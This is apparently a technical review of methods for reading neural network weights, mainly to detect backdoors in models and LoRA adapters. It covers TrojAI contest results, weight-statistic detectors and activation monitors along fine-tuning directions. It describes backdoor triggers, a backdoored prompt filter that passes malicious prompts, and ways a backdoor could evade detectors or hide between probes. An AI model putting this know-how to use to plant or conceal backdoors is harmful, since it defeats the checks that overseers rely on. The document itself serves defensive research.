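Neuron symmetry is the main technical obstacle. Each network in Unterthiner and colleagues' zoo has three layers of 16 filters, and the filters in each layer can be reordered in 16! ways without changing what the network computes. Every network therefore has about 9 × 10^39 equivalent files, and a model that takes the weights as a plain list receives each one as a different input.

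Simple statistics avoid the problem because a mean or a percentile does not depend on order, but they discard too much information. Randomly shuffling the weights within each layer would almost certainly break the network, yet the 56 statistics would stay the same and the reader would predict the same accuracy. The reader can therefore detect signs that training went well, but not what the network computes.

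Another remedy is augmentation: training the reader on reordered copies of each network, all with the same label, until it learns to ignore the order. This is easy, but the copies cover only a tiny fraction of the possible orderings. In their survey, Han and colleagues describe a variant that matches the neurons of two networks, then interpolates between their weights to create more training examples.

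A third approach is to design the reader so that order cannot affect its answer. A small counting example shows why this helps. A general second-order function of three inputs has one constant, three coefficients for the inputs themselves and nine for their products, counting x1·x2 and x2·x1 separately. If the output must stay the same under any reordering, the three input coefficients have to be equal. So do the three coefficients of the squares, and so do the six coefficients of the mixed products:

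```
any function:       1 + 3 + 9     = 13 free coefficients
order-independent:  1 + 1 + 1 + 1 =  4 free coefficients

f = a + b·(x1 + x2 + x3) + c·(x1² + x2² + x3²) + d·(x1 + x2 + x3)²
```

The inputs 1, 2 and 3 have a sum of 6 and a sum of squares of 14 in any order, so f also has the same value in any order. With 1,000 inputs, the number of coefficients drops from 1,001,001 to the same four. A reader with fewer coefficients needs fewer example networks to fit them, and it doesn't have to learn from data that order is irrelevant.

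Whole networks are harder, because reordering a hidden layer moves the rows of one matrix and the columns of the next together. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main designs. In DWSNets and neural functional networks, both from 2023, reordering the input network's neurons reorders the intermediate results in the same way, so a final averaging step can remove the order. Graph metanetworks treat the input network as a graph of connected neurons, which lets a single metanetwork handle many architectures. A later design, ScaleGMN, also accounts for rescaling. All of these use only the weights, but they are more complicated to design and build than an ordinary network.

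### One standard form for every LoRA adapter

The remaining remedy is to convert all equivalent files to one standard version, called a canonical form, before giving them to the reader. This can be done exactly for LoRA adapters. The difficulty with adapters is that many pairs of thin matrices B and A have the same product. For any invertible r by r matrix G, replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves BA unchanged, as does simply doubling B and halving A. Neuron order is not a problem, because adapters of the same base model share its numbering.

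Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove this ambiguity with two standard operations. A QR decomposition splits a matrix into perpendicular directions of length 1 and a small matrix that contains everything else. W2T applies it to B and to the transpose of A, multiplies the two small matrices together and computes the SVD of the result. With r = 1, the QR step only separates a vector's length from its direction. The following example uses the adapter from the first section in two equivalent versions:

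```
version 1:  B = (1, 0)   A = (6, 8)   lengths 1 and 10   strength 1 · 10 = 10
version 2:  B = (2, 0)   A = (3, 4)   lengths 2 and 5    strength 2 · 5  = 10

both:       output direction (1, 0), input direction (0.6, 0.8), strength 10
```

This gives the SVD of BA without forming the large matrix. For an adapter with r = 16 on a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, the SVD acts on a 16 by 16 matrix. In Han and colleagues' tests, this shortcut reduced the median time from 73 milliseconds to 0.8. Reversing both directions of a part also leaves the product unchanged, so W2T fixes the signs by convention. If two strengths are equal, their directions are not unique, but this is rare in trained adapters.

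Each part, with its two directions and its strength, then becomes one token for a transformer. One stage combines the parts of each matrix, and the next combines the matrices. The reader has about 18 million parameters and does not run the suspect adapter or its base model.

Han and colleagues tested W2T on four zoos. One contains 10,177 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, each trained on pictures of one celebrity, and the task was to predict 40 attributes of the person. W2T's AUC was 0.90, while three readers that used B and A directly scored between 0.49 and 0.61. It predicted whether the person was male with 98% accuracy. Its AUC was 0.74 for predicting the features of a bird from an adapter trained on a single photograph, and only 0.61 for predicting the emotions in a single sentence that a language model had been fine-tuned on. When they removed the canonical form but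 kept the rest of W2T, its performance on the celebrity adapters fell close to that of the direct readers. GLNet, an earlier reader with the symmetry built into its architecture, also scored 0.90 on the celebrity task, so a reader needs to handle the symmetry but doesn't need the canonical form to do it.

W2T predicted the accuracy of adapters from a zoo of 10,000, all trained on school science questions for a Llama model. Its average error was 0.32 percentage points and its rank correlation was 0.95. The adapters all learned from the same data and differed only in their training settings, so W2T may mainly have been detecting how far training had gone. The adapters used to test it also came from the same zoo as those used to train it.

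In a harder test, Han and colleagues searched 1,296 adapters for those that had learned the same task as a given example. They used the reader they had trained on the science questions, without further training. The pool contained four tasks in nearly equal numbers, so a random ranking would score about 25 out of 100. W2T scored 99 for a harder set of science questions, 88 for programming, 51 for yes-or-no reading questions and 25 for school mathematics, which is no better than chance. In a separate test, a reader fitted to celebrity adapters for version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion worked almost equally well on adapters for version 1.5, a closely related base model.

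### Probing a layer or a whole network

Probing replaces the full set of weights with the responses to a few vectors, called probes. Training adjusts the probes together with the rest of the reader model to make the responses as informative as possible. Where the probes enter determines what the checker runs.

*Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024) introduced ProbeX, which multiplies the weight matrix of one hidden layer by a set of probe vectors. It encodes each resulting response, adds up the encodings and predicts the property from the total. The only operation on the suspect model's weights is a matrix multiplication, and no input passes through the network, so ProbeX belongs in the top row of the scale of what the checker runs.

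A single layer is enough because ProbeX works within a Model Tree, a family of models fine-tuned from the same ancestor. It trains a separate expert for each tree. *The Reference Matters* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that this restriction helps because models in a tree start from identical weights, so only the weight difference ΔW distinguishes them. The paper's method therefore subtracts the ancestor's weights before probing.

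The test on image models was to predict which classes of image had been in each model's fine-tuning data. For ResNets, the simple layer statistics scored 65.8%, ProbeX with four times its usual number of branches scored 89.9%, and a stronger successor scored 91.1%. Subtracting the ancestor's weights raised the successor's score to 96.8%, while subtracting a random matrix of the same overall size barely changed it (91.2%). For models based on DINO, which learns from unlabelled images, the statistics scored 50.5%, which looks like guessing on a yes-or-no question. Subtracting the ancestor's weights made no difference for these models, but a reference matrix learned during training raised accuracy from 77.9% to 79.1%.

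The learned reference can start from the average of the tree's training models instead of a copy of the ancestor. This works about as well, provided that the models all belong to that tree. For three trees with the same architecture, an ordinary clustering algorithm correctly sorted all 2,988 models by their weights. When Shin and colleagues deliberately filled 10% of each tree's training set with models from other trees, accuracy fell by 3.6 to 5.3 points. They have not tested the method on language models.

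Sarangi and colleagues send probes through the whole network instead. This needs no data once the probes exist, but it runs the suspect model on generated inputs, which is the third row of the scale. It also avoids most of the symmetry problem. Equivalent files give the same outputs, so symmetry doesn't affect a reader that uses only outputs. The files' hidden values can still differ in order and scale, so a reader that uses hidden values must account for symmetry. Sarangi and colleagues' own reader, HiddenProbe, ignores the order of each layer's hidden values.

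They also proved that almost any 2q + 1 probes completely determine the function of a network with q weights and a smooth activation function such as tanh. That is 19 probes for a network shaped like the nine-number example and 9,941 for one with 4,970 weights. If the checker also records the hidden values of a fully connected network, one more probe than the width of its widest layer is enough, except in rare cases. Practical readers typically use 16 to 256 probes, far fewer than 2q + 1.

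Agreement on a finite set of probes cannot guarantee that two ReLU networks compute the same function. Sarangi and colleagues prove that for any such set, there are two networks, each with three hidden neurons, that agree on every probe but differ somewhere between them. They construct a narrow bump in the function that fits in a gap between probes. A backdoor confined to a small region of inputs could go unnoticed in the same way.

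The table compares how well readers rank networks by accuracy, measured by Kendall's τ. The scores come from different papers, so the test sets may differ slightly.

| Weight reader | Runs the suspect model? | CIFAR-10, one architecture | CIFAR-10, varied architectures | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics (Unterthiner and colleagues) | No | 0.93 | not tested | 0.85 |
| Neural functional network | No | 0.934 | not tested | 0.931 |
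| NG-T, a graph-based reader | No | 0.935 | 0.817 | 0.872 |
| ScaleGMN | No | 0.941 | not tested | not tested |
| ProbeGen, which uses only final outputs | Yes | 0.957 | 0.932 | 0.873 |
| HiddenProbe | Yes | 0.965 | 0.940 | 0.957 |

On CIFAR-10 networks of one architecture, years of work on symmetry improved the score by only about 0.01 over the 2020 statistics. Running the network helps more, especially when architectures vary. But anyone willing to run the suspect model who has labelled test data can measure its accuracy directly, so probing a whole network is mainly useful when there is no such data or the property is harder to test.

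### Recognizing a dataset and recognizing a kind of data

*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) is the most careful test of what weights reveal about training data, though it is small. Rane fine-tuned a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters twice on each of 18 public datasets, which covered medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and stories. Rane fixed the evaluation procedure before training any of the 36 adapters. The weight reader was a linear classifier that used 48 statistics of each adapter's product BA, mainly its overall size, its largest singular values and how it was distributed over the layers.

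After training on one adapter from each dataset, the classifier identified the dataset of the other adapter every time, while guessing would be right 1 time in 18. Both adapters had been trained on the same sample of text, so Rane trained a third adapter for each dataset on a new sample. Accuracy remained perfect, even though the samples barely overlapped for 15 of the datasets. The statistics therefore reflect the general character of a dataset and not only the particular examples sampled.

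Rane then withheld the adapters from one dataset at a time and tested whether the classifier could identify their domain. For instance, it might have to recognize a medical adapter after learning from adapters trained on other medical datasets. It was right for 15 of the 36 adapters (42%), compared with 20% for guessing. Because the two adapters from each dataset are so similar, the effective sample size is closer to 18 than to 36. The confidence interval that allows for this runs from 19% to 64%, so the result is compatible with guessing. The same kind of classifier was right for 61% of the adapters when it used their activations on 200 neutral prompts and 64% when it used their answers, though both methods require running the model. Rane had expected weights to be the most informative.

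An earlier pilot's 100% accuracy did not establish that the classifier could recognize domains, because it had been trained on an adapter from each test dataset and could predict the domain by identifying the dataset and using its label. Rane discovered this with a control that shuffled the domain labels. A classifier that still succeeds with arbitrary labels cannot be relying on anything that medical datasets have in common.

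Recognition means matching a suspect model to a source already in the model zoo. This can help a publisher who suspects that someone trained an adapter on its archive, because the publisher can train a few reference adapters on the same archive for comparison. An auditor who wants to know whether a model learned from an unknown harmful dataset needs a reader that has learned what such datasets have in common, and perfect recognition of known datasets is not evidence that a reader has learned this.

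The weights may still contain this information despite the gap. Rane's statistics leave out the singular vectors, which contain the directions of the change, and Rane considers this the most likely reason for the weak result. Readers that retain directions have done better on unfamiliar material. Shin and colleagues' method identified the class of a Stable Diffusion adapter's training images with 98.5% accuracy even for classes not used to fit the reader. However, it had a much larger zoo to learn from, and a new class of image is probably closer to some known class than one medical dataset is to another.

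A weight reader can also fail without warning. Rane trained five more adapters, one for each domain, with r = 64 instead of 16. A larger r changes the size and spectrum of the weight difference, and the classifier labelled all five adapters as medical. An auditor can catch some of these failures by checking whether the suspect model's statistics lie within the range of the zoo and whether the reader gives the same answer for models known to be different.

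## Screening models for backdoors with weight statistics

A weight reader trained with the labels "backdoored" and "clean" is a backdoor detector. The most thoroughly tested detectors of this kind use a list of simple statistics from each weight matrix. They never run the suspect model, but whoever builds one has to run the example models to confirm that their backdoors work. The procedure is as follows:

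1. Collect clean and backdoored models with the same architecture as the suspect.
2. Compute the same statistics for every weight matrix in every model. If the models are all fine-tunes of one base model, subtract its weights first.
3. Train a classifier on the resulting lists of numbers. Random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, are common choices.
4. Set a threshold using labelled models that played no part in training the classifier.
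5. Compute the suspect's statistics and compare its score with the threshold.

### What the statistics measure

Norms measure the size of a matrix. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the spectral norm is the largest singular value. Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. It is 1 if a single direction carries all the strength and higher if several directions share it. Spectral entropy also measures this spread. It is the sum of −p·ln p over all singular values, where p is each value's share of their total. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the entries' distance from their mean, divided by their squared variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and rises above that if a few entries are extreme.

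The example below compares the matrix with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3) from the first section with another matrix of the same overall size:

```
singular values 10 and 5
  squared Frobenius norm = 6² + 8² + 4² + 3² = 10² + 5² = 125
  stable rank            = 125 / 10²                    = 1.25
  spectral entropy       = −(2/3·ln 2/3 + 1/3·ln 1/3)   = 0.64

singular values 11 and 2
  squared Frobenius norm = 11² + 2²                     = 125
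  stable rank            = 125 / 11²                    = 1.03
  spectral entropy       = −(11/13·ln 11/13 + 2/13·ln 2/13) = 0.43
```

The second matrix concentrates more of its strength in one direction, so its stable rank and entropy are lower. A backdoor could plausibly have this effect on a weight difference, because linking one trigger to one response is simple and may need only one strong direction.

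Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, found that the average norms of clean and backdoored models overlapped almost completely in a set of image classifiers, although one might expect backdoored models to have larger norms because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. A detector that used the average was right half the time. A random forest given the norm of each matrix separately was right 64% of the time, so the norms did contain some information, but Huster and colleagues could not explain why.

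Row sums of the last weight matrix have a clearer rationale. Reese and colleagues describe a method from the University of California, San Diego, that uses them to check image classifiers for a trigger that sends every input to one class. In such a network, the features of any image must count as evidence for the target class, so that class's row accumulates positive weights. The analyst adds up each row and tests for a single outlier. If the sums are 1.9, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 6.0, Dixon's Q test divides the gap below the largest value by the full range, which gives 3.7/4.1 = 0.90. With five values, anything above about 0.71 is significant at the 5% level. The method can work without example models, but they help in choosing a threshold because the normal variation between rows depends on the architecture and the dataset.

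### Classifying the weights themselves

Huster and colleagues' own detector treats every weight as a feature instead of using summary statistics. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each weight by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the model has a backdoor. A model can have hundreds of millions of weights, but the detector's builder may have only a hundred example models, so most of the method consists of discarding weights.

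Huster and colleagues first train a separate classifier on each matrix and keep the 25 matrices that work best on held-out models. Without this step, weights from an embedding matrix with 20 million entries could crowd out more useful weights from a much smaller layer. They then calculate an AUC for each remaining weight on its own, keep the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5, and fit the final classifier to those.

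Huster and colleagues also divide each matrix by its standard deviation. If the models share a base model, they subtract its weights too. This subtraction raised the classifier's AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in one TrojAI round and from 0.90 to 0.97 in another, even though subtracting the same numbers from every model cannot by itself make two groups easier to separate with a linear rule.

For models trained from different random starts, sorting the entries of each weight matrix by size removes the effect of neuron order. For example, the lists (3, −1, 2) and (2, 3, −1) both become (−1, 2, 3). On models from a 2022 contest, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign classifiers. Sorting makes detection worse when the models share a base model, because a weight's position is then informative. In a TrojAI round with fine-tuned language models,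 it lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81.

### Results from TrojAI

TrojAI was a series of contests, each with a new set of models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners built the models and divided them into three groups. They published the training models with labels, which the competing teams used to develop detectors. NIST then ran each detector on hidden test models, on machines without network access. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, which allowed them to tune a detector gradually to the test models. NIST kept a third group, also hidden, to check for this.

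The table shows the AUC in the rounds for which Reese and colleagues or Huster and colleagues report weight-analysis results. The summary statistics, which cover norms, ranks, moments and eigenvalues, come from a team at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley that includes Michael Mahoney. The last column shows the best competing entry that Huster and colleagues found on the public leaderboard. That entry may have run the suspect model.

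| Round | What the models do | Summary statistics | Linear classification | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Detect objects in images | not given | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Classify images | not given | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Detect malware (first round) | 0.99 | not given | not given |
| 13 | Detect objects in images | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Navigate a simulated world | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
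| 15 | Answer questions about a text | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Navigate a varied simulated world | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Detect malware (second round) | 0.99 | not given | not given |
| 18 | Detect malware (third round) | 0.72 | not given | not given |

In most rounds, weight analysis came close to the best entry. Computing the summary statistics and scoring all the models took 9 to 50 minutes in every round except the thirteenth, where the team extracted many more features and needed 34 hours.

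A detector with a high AUC could still give poor probabilities. In round 18 the summary-statistics detector had a cross-entropy of 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every model a 50% probability of having a backdoor. It ranked models better than chance but sometimes gave a high probability to the wrong answer, so an auditor should not read its output as the probability of a backdoor.

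More elaborate methods of reading weights did worse than summary statistics. A team at SRI International built networks that ignore the order of neurons and layers. On what was evidently the first malware round, these networks reached an AUC of 0.67 from histograms of weights and eigenvalues and 0.80 from the raw weights, compared with 0.99 from summary statistics. Reese and colleagues suggest that treating the layers as interchangeable may have been too strong an assumption.

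The most informative failure was in Round 13, where the test models differed from the training models in their triggers and in other ways, and linear classification did no better than guessing. Only one entry exceeded 0.8, and it used a form of trigger inversion, which requires running the suspect model.

A new trigger alone does not always defeat a detector. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks on pictures of clothing, with either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. A detector trained on one trigger detected the other with an AUC between 0.83 and 1.00, provided it sorted the weights. This was an easier test than round 13, because the two groups of networks were otherwise made in the same way.

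*Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* describes an earlier detector with a similar weakness, a neural network trained on the weights of about 4,000 clean and backdoored image classifiers. It detected backdoors accurately when the triggers were of the kind in its training set, but had only "some success" with other kinds.

The results from the language rounds also need careful reading. Round 9 covered three tasks and three architectures, and Huster and colleagues had to train a separate classifier for each combination on only about 23 models. Many of these classifiers performed poorly. After they added models from the test group, which NIST had since released, the average AUC on the remaining hidden models was 0.77. Round 15 had a single task and about 40 training models per architecture, and the AUC was 0.97.

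The models in round 15 are also small by current standards. Their files average about 570 megabytes, or roughly 140 million weights at the usual precision. TrojAI first used large language models in round 19, whose published training set contained only 12 models, all fine-tuned from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The results for summary statistics stop at round 18, so the programme's good scores for language models are little evidence of how well these statistics would work on models of that size.

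### Detectors for LoRA adapters

Example sets are much easier to build for adapters than for whole models, because adapters take little compute to train and share a base model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in the 21st layer: the largest singular value, its share of the total, the Frobenius norm, the spectral entropy and the kurtosis. A logistic regression turns the 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. If the scores of the clean and backdoored validation adapters don't overlap, the threshold is a quarter of the way up the gap between them. For example, if the highest clean score is 0.2 and the lowest backdoored score is 0.8, the threshold is 0.35.

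An earlier version of *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* reported 97% accuracy and a false-positive rate below 2% for one Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The latest version also covers a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. For each of the three models, the detector correctly classified all 50 clean and all 50 backdoored test adapters.

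These figures come from a relatively easy test. The backdoored adapters used for calibration and those used for testing shared the same two types of trigger, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The clean test adapters were trained on four datasets that were all represented in the calibration set. The adapters also seem to have modified only the layer that the detector reads, whereas adapters in public repositories commonly modify every layer. Even under these conditions, zero false alarms in 50 trials is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 6%.

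No single statistic worked well for all three base models. The two measures of size were weak for all three, with average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.65 on the calibration adapters. Kurtosis alone reached an AUC of 0.98 for Llama but only 0.79 for Gemma, where entropy did better. A detector fitted to one base model therefore needs refitting for another. The choice of layer also mattered. On a combined measure of how well the two groups separate, layers 3 and 9 scored 0.27 and 0.07, while layers 21 and 27 scored 0.79 and 0.74.

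Travis Lelle tested a simpler statistic in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. Lelle's adapters turn a small Qwen model into a filter that recognizes malicious prompts, and the backdoor makes the filter pass any prompt that begins with a particular citation. Lelle computes the Frobenius norm of the product BA for each of the 196 matrices, adjusts it for the matrix's dimensions, and takes the standard deviation of the adjusted norms. A high value means fine-tuning changed some matrices much more than others. Across 34 adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation perfectly separated clean adapters from backdoored ones. The backdoor's traces were strongest in the MLP matrices, which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector does not examine.

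When Lelle trained adapters with r = 8 or r = 32 instead of 16, the statistic still perfectly separated backdoored from clean adapters at each setting. But the threshold from r = 16 missed every backdoored adapter with r = 8 and flagged every clean adapter with r = 32. An auditor can avoid this failure by reading r from the adapter's configuration file and calibrating the threshold for it.

### Why larger models are harder to screen

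Reese and colleagues found that detection became less accurate as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. They attribute this to spare capacity in large networks, which allows a backdoor to be spread over many tiny weight changes that add up to a strong effect. In a small network that needs most of its weights for its main task, a backdoor requires large, conspicuous changes. By this argument, the difficulty of the task matters as much as the size of the network, since a large network with an easy task has the most spare capacity. Huster and colleagues saw a similar pattern in round 9, where their detector did worse on the question-answering models with the larger RoBERTa architecture than on those with two simpler ones.

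The second explanation concerns the detector. Larger models supply more features, and with few examples some features will separate the two groups by luck. Suppose none of a model's 100 million weights carries any information about backdoors, and they all vary independently. The number of weights that would still separate the example models perfectly is about:

```
12 backdoored, 11 clean:   100 million / 676,039      = 148
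20 backdoored, 20 clean:   100 million / 69 billion   = 0.001
```

The divisor is half the number of ways to split the models into two groups of those sizes, because a weight can separate them in either direction. With 23 examples, a method that selects the most discriminating weights will find many that separate the groups only by chance, but with 40 it will almost certainly find none that do so perfectly. This may explain much of the difference between rounds 9 and 15, and it fits Huster and colleagues' estimate that their method generally needs about 50 training models.

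The two explanations are hard to separate in TrojAI's results because NIST deliberately published fewer training models as the programme went on. It published 1,000 for the first image round in 2020, 120 for round 15 and 12 for the first round with large language models. The third malware round appears to have had both larger networks and fewer training models than the first two. It used ResNets with 18 or 34 layers instead of small feedforward networks, and its first version came with 48 training models instead of 120. The round may simply have been hard, since a team that used trigger inversion also scored only 0.71 on it. Reese and colleagues advise caution about the effect of size, because architectures are not strictly comparable and a backdoor may be easier to see in a ResNet than in a VGG network of similar size.

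Lelle repeated the adapter experiment on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.65, and no related statistic exceeded 0.70. Khilar cites this as evidence that detection degrades with scale. But this test had only 4 clean adapters and 19 backdoored ones. In a sample that small, a statistic with no predictive value would average an AUC of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.16, so 0.65 is indistinguishable from guessing and the true AUC is very uncertain.

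The larger model also learned the backdoor from fewer examples. Five poisoned examples produced a 58% attack success rate in the larger model but no effect in the smaller one. Some of the 19 adapters were trained on as few as three, which presumably left a fainter trace. The random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did.

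Lelle's third experiment makes size a less convincing explanation. On a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters, the statistic that had been perfect for the small Qwen model scored 0.56. Four other statistics separated the adapters perfectly, but there were only six adapters, and with so few, some statistics are likely to work by chance if enough are tried. Lelle's results are therefore stronger evidence that a detector must be recalibrated for each base model than that backdoors are harder to detect in large models.

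### When a detector has learned the training recipe

The backdoored and clean example models can differ in ways unrelated to backdoors. If whoever made the backdoored models trained them for longer or used a different learning rate, a classifier can score perfectly by recognizing that difference. It would then flag harmless models with an unusual training history and miss backdoored models with an ordinary one.

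A detector trained on weight statistics usually works much better on models from its own training collection than on models from other collections. A random split into training and test models will not reveal this problem, because both sets were made with the same recipe. Withholding every model with a particular trigger, or every model from one source, is a more informative test. NIST did something similar when it ran several kinds of detectors on image rounds other than the one they were built for. Many that had done well on their own round did poorly on the others.

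A score that changes with a harmless setting is another warning sign. Lelle's statistic changed with r and, in the largest model, with the seed. Khilar found the same problem with a detector based on the size of weight differences. It flagged two of six clean models when their training recipe differed from that of the reference models. Rescaling every weight difference to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught all the backdoored models.

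Without sorting the weights, Huster and colleagues' method reached a suspiciously high AUC of 1.00 on one set of image classifiers from the same contest. These classifiers were trained from different random starts, so the weight at a fixed position should mean little. On the digit and traffic-sign classifiers, also trained from different random starts, the method was close to guessing without sorting. The AUC of 1.00 may have come from weights whose order is fixed, such as the biases of the output layer, but a difference in how the clean and backdoored models were trained could also explain it.

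The most direct check is to train clean models with the backdoor recipe, adding the same number of extra examples with the same kind of unusual phrase but keeping the answers correct. Khilar used phrases like this as decoys, alongside real triggers. If a detector flags models that contain only decoys, it is responding to the unusual phrase or the extra training, not to the harmful behaviour. Even if a detector passes this check, an attacker who knows which statistics it uses could evade it by training the backdoored model to keep those statistics within the normal range.

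## Comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model

The detectors in the previous section return a score. An auditor who has the base model can also examine what fine-tuning changed, and can sometimes recover a word from the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

### What subtraction removes and what the auditor needs

Subtracting the base model's weights can improve detection even when the backdoor is strong. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) tested a monitor on five chat models that other researchers had backdoored during training on human feedback. Using the weight difference, the monitor flagged at least 98.7% of prompts containing the trigger in every model. Using the fine-tuned model's full weights, it flagged 100% in two of the models but only 7% in another, even with a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

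The base model has to be the immediate predecessor of the fine-tune. Llama 2, for instance, has a pretrained version and a chat version. If someone adds a backdoor to the chat version and the auditor subtracts the pretrained one, the result also includes all the weight changes from the developer's chat training. A difference much larger than that of a known fine-tune suggests that the auditor has the wrong base model or that the neurons are in a different order. The base model must also be clean, because a backdoor already in it cancels out in the subtraction.

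Some methods need several clean fine-tunes of the same base model as well. These show which changes almost any fine-tune makes.

### Directions that a fine-tune reads and writes

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) divides a transformer's matrices into readers and writers. Readers, which include the Q, K and V matrices of attention and the input matrices of the MLP, take the residual stream as input. Writers, which are the O matrix and the MLP's output matrix, add their results to the stream. The output directions in the SVD of a writer's weight difference show what the model has learned to add, and the input directions in the SVD of a reader's show what it has learned to respond to. A trigger should therefore be easier to find in the readers, and the hidden behaviour in the writers.

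The way training works explains why a backdoor might produce a strong direction. Each training step changes a matrix by an error signal multiplied by the input that the matrix received. Suppose a small matrix receives the same input in two steps:

```
input in both steps:   (0.6, 0.8)
error signals:         (−3, 0) and (−1, 1)
learning rate:         0.5

change = −0.5 · [(−3, 0) + (−1, 1)] × (0.6, 0.8)
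       = (2, −0.5) × (0.6, 0.8)
       = rows (1.2, 1.6) and (−0.3, −0.4)
```

The error signals point in different directions, but the total change has only one input direction, the one both steps shared. Real training data contain many different inputs, so the weight difference is a sum of many such changes. A phrase that recurs in hundreds of examples and determines the answer in each should contribute one of the stronger changes.

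The strongest directions still leave out most of the change. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, found that the top 16 directions accounted for 15 to 19% of the squared size of the change to the MLP's output matrix in a typical layer. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), an audit of a medical model, likewise found that the update was spread over many directions.

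### Monitoring activations along the changed directions

Watch the Weights describes a two-step method, and only the first step works from the weights alone. For each layer, the analyst computes how fine-tuning changed the two matrices that write to the residual stream, then keeps the 20 strongest output directions of each difference. This step requires no data, but it produces only a list of unlabelled vectors.

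The second step runs the suspect model on users' conversations. For every token, the monitor calculates the cosine similarity between the model's activation and each direction. The similarity is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The monitor records the lowest and highest values so far for each direction. Suppose the values for one direction have ranged from −0.12 to 0.15, and a new prompt produces 0.41. The monitor flags that prompt and widens the range to include 0.41.

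False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more conversations. If the nth conversation is no different in kind from the earlier ones, it has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in any one direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because an unusual conversation tends to set new extremes in many directions at once.

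The table shows results for models based on Llama 2 7B. The monitor can flag a conversation after reading the prompt or while the model is answering.

| Training method | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
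| LoRA | Any one of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tune (15 checkpoints) | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tune (15 checkpoints) | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tune (15 checkpoints) | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Human feedback (5 models) | One phrase or string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

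Zhong and Raghunathan summarize these detection rates as 93 to 100%, which omits the LoRA model's 67%. They attribute the lower rate to two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary chats and so widen the normal range. But when they trained a replacement model with three rare trigger words, the monitor still flagged only 70% by the end of the answer, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

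An earlier version of the paper reported lower rates for full fine-tunes, 56 to 99% by the end of the answer. The backdoored models in that version often produced incoherent text, and Zhong and Raghunathan retrained them on better data. The improvement seems to come more from the new test models than from the monitor.

All these figures measure the share of attacks that the monitor catches when someone uses the trigger, not the share of backdoored models that an auditor would identify before deployment. A monitor like this can protect a model in use, but it can't detect a trigger until someone types it.

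### What the directions revealed in public models

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to investigate how developers had fine-tuned three public models: OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each model on a million conversations and collected the conversations with the most extreme similarities to each direction. A language model then summarized each group of ten in at most ten words.

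The summaries mentioned emojis for 26 of Qwen's directions, compared with one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. On 50 prompts that invited emojis, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen ranked first on both measures, but OLMo used emojis more often than Llama despite having fewer emoji directions. All three models also had directions linked to prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and about 0.1% of a sample of OLMo's fine-tuning data concerned Midjourney.

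This kind of audit misses a lot. Political content made up about 2 to 4% of the OLMo sample, but none of the OLMo summaries mentioned politics. Many summaries were also too vague to be useful, and about half to two-thirds of them, depending on the model, contained the word "multilingual". The audit could not have ruled out a backdoor in any of the three models, because the conversations may not have included the trigger.

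### Turning directions into words

An auditor can label the directions without running the suspect model. In its last step, a language model scores every token by comparing the final residual-stream vector with a vector stored for that token. The auditor can apply the same comparison to a direction from the weight difference to get a ranked list of tokens, a technique called the logit lens.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the logit lens on five backdoors they had trained into Qwen3.5-4B. One backdoor makes the model include a fact about whales in its answer whenever the trigger appears. For that backdoor, the logit lens ranked no whale-related word higher than 28th out of 72,558 candidates. It may have done no better partly because it ignores how later layers transform a direction before it reaches the output.

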